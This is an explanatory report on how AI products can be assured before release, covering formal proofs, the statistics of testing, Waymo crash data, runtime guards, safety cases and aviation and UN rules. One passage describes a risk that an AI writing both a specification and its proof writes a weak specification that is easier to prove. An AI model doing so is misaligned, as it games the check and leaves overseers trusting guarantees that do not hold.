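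In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in the physical world. Earlier projects of this kind could continue. While building its models, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, which gives an idea of how much work a world model takes.

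Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now runs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The £18 million now goes into tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show whether good world models are possible. But the programme will probably end without showing whether they are possible for anything like a national power grid.

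Cybersecurity suits the method because the model of the world can stay small. An attacker on a network can only send bits, so ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, describes the possible points of attack as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". This leaves out phishing, badly configured systems and tampering by suppliers, among other things. ARIA cites estimates that attacks needing neither deception nor a compromised supplier account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even if the method stopped all of them, most of the damage would be left to other defences.

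ARIA plans to fund three to six teams, each working in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA includes the attacks partly because "the specification itself may be incomplete", according to the call. In mid-November 2026, ARIA's updated programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, still invited applications and had not announced the first teams.

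### What cheap proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, but the benchmark supplied the specifications. Ammann expects that as proofs get longer and fewer people read them, trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

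Quick proofs can help people write better specifications, though. A maker who gets an answer within an hour can test a specification, look at the oddest program that satisfies it, and correct the wording. For the braking command, an AI would soon come up with a car that brakes at full force whenever it moves. Ammann's programme funds tools that show people such surprising consequences of their specifications, but someone who knows what cars are for still has to recognise that this one is useless.

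An AI that writes both the specification and the proof creates a new risk, because it may write a weak specification that is easier to prove. A checker such as Rocq would accept the result, since the proof is valid. People therefore have to read the specification even if they never look at the proof, and the specification has to be short and clear enough for them to notice what is missing.

Even if the maker of the CV-ranking program could afford a proof for every version, it would still have to choose between the two kinds of fairness and so decide which applicants should bear the errors.

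## How much can testing establish before release?

Makers can show a car many pedestrians and count how often it fails to brake, even though they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like. The count gives an estimate of the failure rate, and probability theory gives the lowest rate that a given number of tests can support.

### Three divided by n

Suppose that a product fails in a share p of the cases it meets in use, and that a tester draws n of these cases at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

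(1 − p)ⁿ.

If there are no failures, how large could p still be? By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So with 95% confidence,

p < 3/n.

A thousand tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. A single failure in the thousand raises the limit to about 0.47%.

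The formula also assumes that the maker gets only one attempt. A product that fails in 0.3% of cases has a 5% chance of passing a thousand tests. If a maker tries 20 different versions, each with that failure rate, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%. An assessor who reads only the last test report would not know about the earlier failed versions.

### A billion hours

The usual target for aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the formula, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets the target still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically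 somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. They also note that the official target excludes software faults.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around this problem and found none that worked for systems such as flight controls. One idea is to repair each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach an aviation-grade target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

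Testing finds common bugs early, so the ones that remain are rare and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by majority vote. If two versions each failed on one input in 10,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 100 million. Testing each version on about 30,000 inputs would then be enough to support that joint rate. But experiments have shown that separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

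A maker can also cite its record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Much of a conformity assessment checks the development process, but this kind of evidence can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours either.

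They calculate that an observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and sees it run for t hours in testing without failing, should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running another s hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make few decisions. If a system receives one input a day in use but a laboratory can test ten a second, reaching their target takes about 16 months. Many AI products, such as software that reads X-rays, receive inputs much less often than flight controls do. But 16 months of testing at that speed requires more than 400 million inputs, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. If people mislabel even 1% of the test cases, the tester can't measure a failure rate of one in a million.

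Most AI products don't need to be that reliable. A CV-ranking program that wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 would be far better than most recruiters, and a few thousand well-chosen tests could support a claim that it meets that rate. Cars are a harder case because they need to be more reliable.

### How many miles?

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. The calculation uses the same formula, with miles as the trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8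 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the formula requires only some four million miles without one.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor Waymo, which runs a taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. At the national rate, it would have involved about three deaths, so even a perfect record would only just reach 95% confidence. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and reports large reductions in these and in more common kinds of crash:

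| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The comparison uses human drivers' crash rates from the counties where Waymo operates, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars mostly drive. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate because roughly one-third of these crashes are not reported to the police. That correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city, but it is far too small to explain the difference.

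Independent researchers found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, including many without injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

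Waymo's taxis are therefore safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, and the evidence is strongest for crashes that happen often. But no authority could have asked for this evidence before release, because collecting it took years of carrying passengers. Waymo completes a safety case before release to decide whether a new version of the software is ready, and uses the data as a later check on that decision.

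### Where the tests differ from use

The formula holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the cases the product will meet. The braking software with the rounding error, described earlier, passed 2,856 tests, which by the formula would support a failure rate of about 0.1%. But all of those tests used distances in whole metres, which are rare in real driving. On the road, the software would compute too weak a braking command almost every time, though often only slightly too weak.

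Tests can also repeat much of the same information. A thousand consecutive frames from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second cover about half a minute of one street in one kind of weather. If the car recognises a pedestrian in the first frame, it will probably do so in the next, so the thousand frames provide little more evidence than a few separate tests.

Even a good random sample represents only the environment it came from. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Waymo's five cities get hardly any snow, so its record there is a poor guide to how its cars would do in Minneapolis in January. A CV-ranking program tested on applications from engineers may do worse on applications from nurses.

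An average can hide a group for which the product always fails. Suppose that one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and that a car never recognises wheelchair users. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians has a 13.5% chance of including no wheelchair users, in which case the car could pass every test. Testers can deliberately include more wheelchair users, but they need 1,000 of them to support the same 0.3% limit for that group, and they can do this only for groups that somebody has thought of.

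Random testing is weakest against an attacker. If one input in a trillion makes the product fail, a tester will almost certainly never find it, and ordinary users will rarely encounter it. But an attacker will search for that input and, after finding it, use it every time. The accuracy of the traffic-sign networks described earlier did not show how easily slight changes to a picture could fool them. The gap between average and worst-case performance matters even more for language models, because their users can type anything.

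### Simulated miles

Simulation helps most with situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. According to the trade website GlobalSpec, RAND suggests supplementing road tests with methods such as simulators, scenario tests and small pilot projects.

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles of driving. A simulator can stage this 3,000 times overnight, with different speeds, clothes and light. If the car avoids the child every time, the formula supports a failure rate below 0.1% in this situation. Since the situation occurs once per 100,000 miles, that means less than one failure per 100 million miles from this cause. Showing the same on the road would take about 300 million miles.

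The gain depends on information that the simulator does not provide. Someone has to estimate how often children run into the road, and an estimate that is ten times too low makes the result look ten times too good. Someone also has to list the situations, and the calculated risk leaves out any collision that is not on the list.

The simulated child must also be as hard to detect as a real one. Engineers can check this by repeating some of the runs on a track with a dummy, but the same formula applies to the check. If the simulator conceals a fault in one run out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 matching track runs for a 95% chance of noticing. In practice, they have to compare the simulator with reality in common situations and hope that it is equally accurate in rare ones. Even a simulator's makers may be wrong about what it does, as shown by the mismatch that Prebet and colleagues found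 between their simulator and its written description.

Scenario tests can also compare the car with a driver who is better than average. Before release, Waymo compares how well its software avoids collisions with how well a model of a sober driver who is watching the road avoids them. Crash statistics can't provide this comparison because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

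### A certificate from random samples

None of these methods determines what failure rate is low enough, and the AI Act leaves that choice to the provider. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority instead set a tolerated failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, such as the amount of glare or sensor noise the product must cope with. The paper compares δ to a speed limit, which also reflects a decision to accept some accidents.

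The maker would then use a sampling method to show that the failure rate is no higher than δ:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies of it within the range ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and note the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them and check again.
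4. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a random disturbance lifts a wrong answer above a set confidence level.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The tester needs only the network's outputs, so an outside laboratory could repeat the test without access to the weights.

Assuming a bell curve allows testers to estimate small probabilities from small samples. Suppose the network's confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails if that confidence exceeds 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve predicts a value that high about once in a billion draws. But among 1,000 disturbed copies, the highest value would typically be around 0.36. The tester therefore has no data near 0.50, and the check in step 3 can't show that the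 curve still holds there.

Levy and Perl support the method with an earlier comparison by Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025). On the small ACAS Xu networks, that team calculated the exact share of disturbances that cause a failure by dividing up the whole input space. The sampling estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that sampling is accurate for failure rates of a few percent. Their other figures suggest that "within 1%" means within one percentage point. If so, the comparison is hardly relevant to a failure rate of one in a billion, because one percentage point is ten million times as large.

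Yet one in a billion per hour is the target they choose for their main example, the camera system of an automatic emergency brake. They divide this budget between glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example is a procedure on paper, without a measured failure rate, and its numbers don't work out. The margin in step 5 comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With n pictures and 99% confidence it is

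√(ln 100 / 2n).

To get this margin below one in a billion, a maker would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, even if step 4 gave a probability of zero for every picture. At a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and may lead makers to abandon safe models, but at this target it would lead them to abandon every model. For a tolerated failure rate of 1%, about 23,000 pictures would be enough, which is feasible.

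Another gap in step 1 is that the method starts from pictures the network classifies correctly, so a network that misses one in ten pedestrians in ordinary pictures could still get a certificate. An assessor would need a separate accuracy test. The method also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl warn that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic fault.

The values don't always follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. For text with random typing errors, they often failed the check for one, although the estimates came within 0.2 percentage points of exact counts. When the check fails, Levy and Perl propose either narrowing the range of disturbances until it succeeds or trying every possible input, which is rarely practical. With a narrower range, the certificate covers fewer of the disturbances that occur on the road.

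The public threshold, which doesn't depend on this particular sampling method, is probably the more useful half of the proposal. A maker could use ordinary random tests to show that its product meets a δ of 1% or 0.1%, and a competitor or consumer organisation could repeat the tests.

### Testing without a specification

Testing works best when failures are common enough to count and the right answer eventually becomes known. Breast cancer screening meets both conditions. Radiologists miss many cancers, and most of those that matter become apparent within a few years.

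A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists examined each woman's X-rays. In the other group, AI software first scored the X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then examined the low-risk cases and two examined the high-risk ones. In interim results, using the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

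The main question was how many women would be diagnosed with cancer between this screening and the next, since these include the cancers that the screening missed. Gommers and colleagues published the answer in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
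| Cancers found before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI produced no more false alarms than screening without it. The 12% drop in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. But the AI method met the standard the researchers had set beforehand for counting it as no worse, which was ruling out a 20% increase.

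The trial compared outcomes, so nobody had to specify what a tumour looks like. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, health and other factors that might affect the outcomes, including factors nobody had thought to measure. The trial also tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, so it covered mistakes such as a radiologist trusting a wrong score. For the same reason, the results don't apply to a clinic that uses the software without a radiologist.

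Even a trial of this size does not show whether screening with AI saves lives. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have harmed the woman. Finding out whether AI saves lives would take a larger or longer trial. The software was already on sale in Europe when this trial began in 2021, and the main result took almost five years.

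## How are proof and testing combined in one product?

Aircraft collision avoidance is a rare case with a complete specification. ACAS X, the planned successor to the warning system in today's airliners, relies on a table of possible encounters between two aircraft. For each encounter, the table lists a score for every advisory the system could give the pilot, such as "climb" or "turn left", and the advisory with the best score is correct by definition. But the raw table is hundreds of gigabytes. A version roughly 180 times smaller still needs about four gigabytes of memory, and a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has half a gigabyte.

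A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, and the ACAS Xu networks that researchers use to try out verification tools were built for this reason. But such a network gives the wrong advisory in some encounters. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied a way to catch all of these errors.

### A list of the network's mistakes

A Safety Net takes four steps:

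1. Train a small network on the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store the entries that the network gets wrong, together with the correct advisory.
4. In flight, look for the encounter among the stored entries first, and use the network only if it isn't there.

The combined system matches the table on every entry. Even a bad network would be safe in this sense, because it would only make the list of exceptions longer.

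Developers normally keep test data separate from training data, because a network that has memorised its examples may fail on new ones. This network is only meant to memorise a complete table, so the team used the whole table for both training and testing.

The team used two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS tells pilots when to turn, and VCAS tells them when to climb or descend. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and larger ones brought little further benefit. The final versions look like this (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte):

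| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The Safety Net for HCAS is about 860 times smaller than the four gigabytes for the real system, and the one for VCAS is about 18 times smaller. But the team acknowledges that HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than the real one. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the correct advisories, with one byte per entry, would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets need. The team estimates that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB.

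The study shows that the method gives correct advisories, but it provides little evidence that the method saves space. With realistic speeds, each part of ACAS Xu would have roughly 1.2 billion entries. Even a plain list of that size would no longer fit into the flight computer, and nobody has yet built a Safety Net that large.

### Between the entries

The table's entries are points on a grid. HCAS has an entry for every nine degrees of bearing, so it has none for an intruder four degrees to the left of the aircraft's nose. The Safety Net rounds to the nearest entry and treats the intruder as dead ahead. The original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring entries instead. The guarantee of correct advisories therefore holds at the grid points, and between them correctness depends on whether the rounding is good enough.

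An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, also covered the gaps. They divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table's everywhere inside each box. They put a box on the list of exceptions if the tools could not show this. This proof covers infinitely many encounters, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time left before the aircraft are closest.

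One advantage of checking points is that it needs no verification tool, so no one has to trust that such a tool is sound. The check also accounts for rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, provided it runs on the same kind of computer as the aircraft's. Christensen and colleagues used a workstation, where checking all 38.6 million entries would take about half an hour at the speeds they measured, so repeating the check on the aircraft's own computer should be feasible even if that computer is much slower.

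### What the check leaves to testing

Both kinds of Safety Net take as input numbers that describe the encounter. The system Christensen and colleagues have in mind gets these numbers from radio signals in which each aircraft broadcasts its position. If the other aircraft broadcasts a wrong position, the Safety Net returns the advisory that is correct for that position, which may be wrong for the aircraft's actual position.

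The table may also be wrong. It comes from a mathematical model of how aircraft move, and its advisories are best only under that model. Checking whether they keep real aircraft apart takes many simulated encounters and some flight tests. Pilots add uncertainty because they must first judge whether they can follow the advisory safely, and they may react late or do something else.

These tests do not have to look for the network's rare mistakes at the grid points, though, because the exhaustive check has already found them all.

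### A guard that can overrule the network

Few products have a table of correct answers, but many have an exact description of what must never happen and a safe fallback. For these products, a small, formally verified program can monitor the network and override it when necessary. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can prove safe, and a switch between them. The switch must hand over control while the simple controller can still prevent an emergency.

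The simplified car from the start of this report, which must never reach position zero, shows how this works. With the car at position p and up to T seconds until the next choice, its proof allows only velocities v for which

p + Tv > 0.

A guard can apply this check to every velocity that a network proposes. If a velocity fails, the guard replaces it with zero, which always passes because p is positive. The proof then holds for any network, including one that outputs random numbers. A guard could also have enforced the proven limits that the two controllers trained by Prebet and colleagues violated.

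A shield is a guard that blocks certain actions in each situation, using rules computed in advance. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve adds up to two litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 94 litres. Below that level, a network can learn by trial and error when opening the valve saves the most energy, without the tank overflowing. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to trial-and-error learning in 2018.

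Only testing can show how often the guard intervenes. A car whose guard brakes every few minutes may meet all its safety rules and still make its passengers carsick.

The CV-ranking program is a poor candidate for a guard. It has a safe fallback, passing an application to a recruiter, but nobody has an exact rule for when to do so.

### How far to stay behind the car ahead

The best-known guard for self-driving cars is a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

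d = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b − w²/2B.

Here v is the car's own speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The car needs τ seconds to respond, and the rule assumes it accelerates at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at B or less. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the car ahead.

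At 50 km/h for both cars, with τ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 23 metres. The guard brakes when the distance is smaller and otherwise leaves control to the network. As long as the assumptions hold, the car never runs into the one ahead, whatever the network outputs. Another car may still hit it from behind, but under these rules the other driver would be at fault.

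The guard needs an accurate distance measurement. Suppose the sensors report 30 metres when the car ahead is only 20 metres away, so the guard does not brake. If the car ahead then makes an emergency stop, the cars collide at 17 km/h or more in the worst case that the rule allows for. The guard also fails if the sensors miss the car ahead altogether.

The maker can build in a margin. If the sensors are never wrong by more than two metres, the guard can subtract two metres from every measurement and keep its guarantee. Whether they're ever wrong by more than that is a matter for testing. The same goes for the brakes, the response time and the behaviour of the car ahead. The proof connects these tests by a simple inequality:

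chance of hitting the car ahead ≤ sum of the chances that each assumption fails.

This holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together, so it avoids the problem of separately written programs sharing the same bugs.

The inequality makes the enormous mileages from the previous section more manageable, though it does not eliminate them. By fitting a more precise sensor to the test cars, testers can count large distance errors without waiting for crashes. To show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 100,000 hours, they need 300,000 hours without one, which 100 cars driving day and night would complete in about four months. This claim is much weaker than matching the human death rate, but most distance errors would not lead to a crash, let alone a death.

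### Fitting the evidence together

The proof, the tests and the maker's working methods must together show that the car is safe, and the usual way to argue this is with a safety case. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes a safety case as claims about the system, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. The maker splits the main claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence.

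For the claim that the car doesn't run into the one ahead on a motorway, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the assumptions hold, the guard prevents the collision | Proof |
| The distance is off by more than two metres less than once in 100,000 hours | Road tests with a more precise sensor |
| The car responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Track tests on wet roads with worn tyres |
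| The car stops driving itself when it starts to snow | Simulation and track tests |
| The car runs the software that the proof is about | Audit of how the maker releases software |

The main claim could be false even if every row is true, because no row covers a car that cuts in from the next lane and is suddenly five metres away. A reviewer who only checks the evidence row by row would miss this, so looking for missing rows is probably the most important part of a review.

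### UN Regulation No. 185

Safety cases are central to new international rules for self-driving cars. The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations voted for the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves new types of car before sale. Countries with other systems, such as the United States, can adapt its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to their own law. Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations' official notice (2026).

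UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what makers have to do:

- They run a safety management system for the car's whole life, and auditors examine it.
- They show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.
- They use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that their test environments, including the simulators, are credible.
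- They monitor the cars in service and report on their performance.
- They fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft for the twin regulation. The maker has to describe the operating domain, including road types, weather and lighting, and argue that the system is safe enough within it. The draft sets no numerical limits for how well the car must drive. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on what counts as causing a collision. A rule like the one for following distance is one way to define this.

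The forum's report on its March 2026 session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), confirms that both texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring. The report doesn't explain why, but others who made the same choice earlier did. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023), which advised the British government on slow-moving automated vehicles, recommended safety cases because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard way to show it was safe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rule for automated cars, gives their complexity as the reason for requiring the maker's documents as well as tests.

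Another weakness of fixed tests is that the maker knows them in advance. A car that avoids a dummy in each of 50 published scenarios may have learned only those scenarios. But fixed tests make it possible to compare cars. China's national standard, which was awaiting approval in June 2026, adds uniform test scenarios to the UN's combination of methods, according to Beijing Daily's Chinese-language report *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

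Manufacturers and authorities still have to agree on what the new rules mean in practice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that a guidance document is in preparation and that the forum may adopt it in March 2027.

### An argument written to persuade

A safety case is an argument by the company that wants to sell the car. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) welcomes the requirement but warns that, without independent review, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also asks how anyone will measure whether a car drives as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

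The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected more generally in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006 is an example. It caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

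Defenders of safety cases reply that the maker's judgment isn't final. Under the UN rules, the authority reviews the management system, evaluates the safety case and can run its own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an EU proposal that would let the assessor start from the claims in the safety case when choosing these tests. If the maker claims that the car stops driving itself when it starts to snow, the assessor can test that, at least in a simulator, so a maker that makes a clear claim risks being proved wrong.

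This reply is convincing where an authority actually runs such tests. The reviewer has to try to prove the maker wrong, not just be independent. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave's review also criticised. In the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars, Consumer Reports wants the government either to evaluate safety cases itself or to require independent experts to do so.

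Reports from cars in service can also expose a bad safety case. Consumer Reports asks that these reports include miles driven, because a crash count means little without that figure.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities have gone furthest in specifying the evidence a maker needs for the network itself. Under their existing software rules, they expect engineers to measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure reaches 100% immediately in a neural network, because a single test exercises every unit to some degree.

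The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has therefore developed what it calls learning assurance. Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA adds another V for collecting the data and for training and checking the network, which turns the drawing into a W. Among other things, the maker must show that:

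- the data suit the operating domain, without critical gaps;
- the network performs well on data that played no part in its training;
- its performance on new inputs stays within a stated limit;
- moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't make it worse.

The limit on errors for new inputs is the hardest to provide. Limits derived from statistical theory are often too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets this requirement exactly, because its inputs are always rounded to grid points and it has no errors at any of them. A network that recognises runways in camera pictures has no complete table to check, so its maker has to rely mostly on tests.

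Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will accept neural networks only in components graded C, D or E, and only if the networks have finished learning before they are installed.

The American FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests a good cruising altitude. The network is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestion. Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance.

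A joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is meant to combine the two approaches. The FAA has doubts about it because the draft concentrates on how the maker develops a network. The FAA would rather see measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. However, a careful process can still produce a bad network, and the measurements are only as reliable as the test data.

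The standard is also late. A first ballot in 2025 brought about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard. They were then aiming for June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only networks that no longer learn in service, and only up to level C. ACAS X would probably be above that limit, because a wrong collision-avoidance advisory can steer two aircraft towards each other. If so, makers could not use the new standard for the Safety Net, even though its network is one of the very few that anyone has checked against a complete specification.

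## Can a general-purpose model be assessed before release?

After rounding, the two Safety Nets have fewer than 40 million possible inputs, and each input has one correct answer. A chatbot has neither advantage. Its language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a laboratory could test, and many of these have more than one acceptable answer.

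A language model is a general-purpose model, which means it can do many tasks and companies build it into many products. Conformity assessment starts from what a product is for, but the same model may write birthday poems, rank CVs and answer a nurse's question about a dose. An error rate of one in a hundred is fine for the poems but far too high for the doses. The model's maker can't set a pass mark for each product, because other companies will invent most of the products after release.

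Agents are even harder to assess. An agent is a model that acts through other software, for instance by editing files or sending emails, so a tester has to judge a chain of actions. Most chatbots also choose each token partly at random, so one good answer is only weak evidence of how the model will answer the same prompt again.

### Proofs about language models

Researchers have mostly proved properties of models that are similar to the language models in use but much smaller. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four positions and 64 possible numbers in each, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its accuracy. The team looked for shorter proofs based on how the network finds its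 answer. These guaranteed less accuracy, and the main obstacle was that small approximation errors accumulated. This suggests that proofs will be difficult for large models, which have too many possible inputs to run and would therefore need a short proof.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves local robustness for networks that judge whether a review is positive, meaning that the judgment on a given review stays the same when the numbers representing one or two of its words change slightly. These networks had up to three layers, whereas GPT-3, a language model from the same year, had 96.

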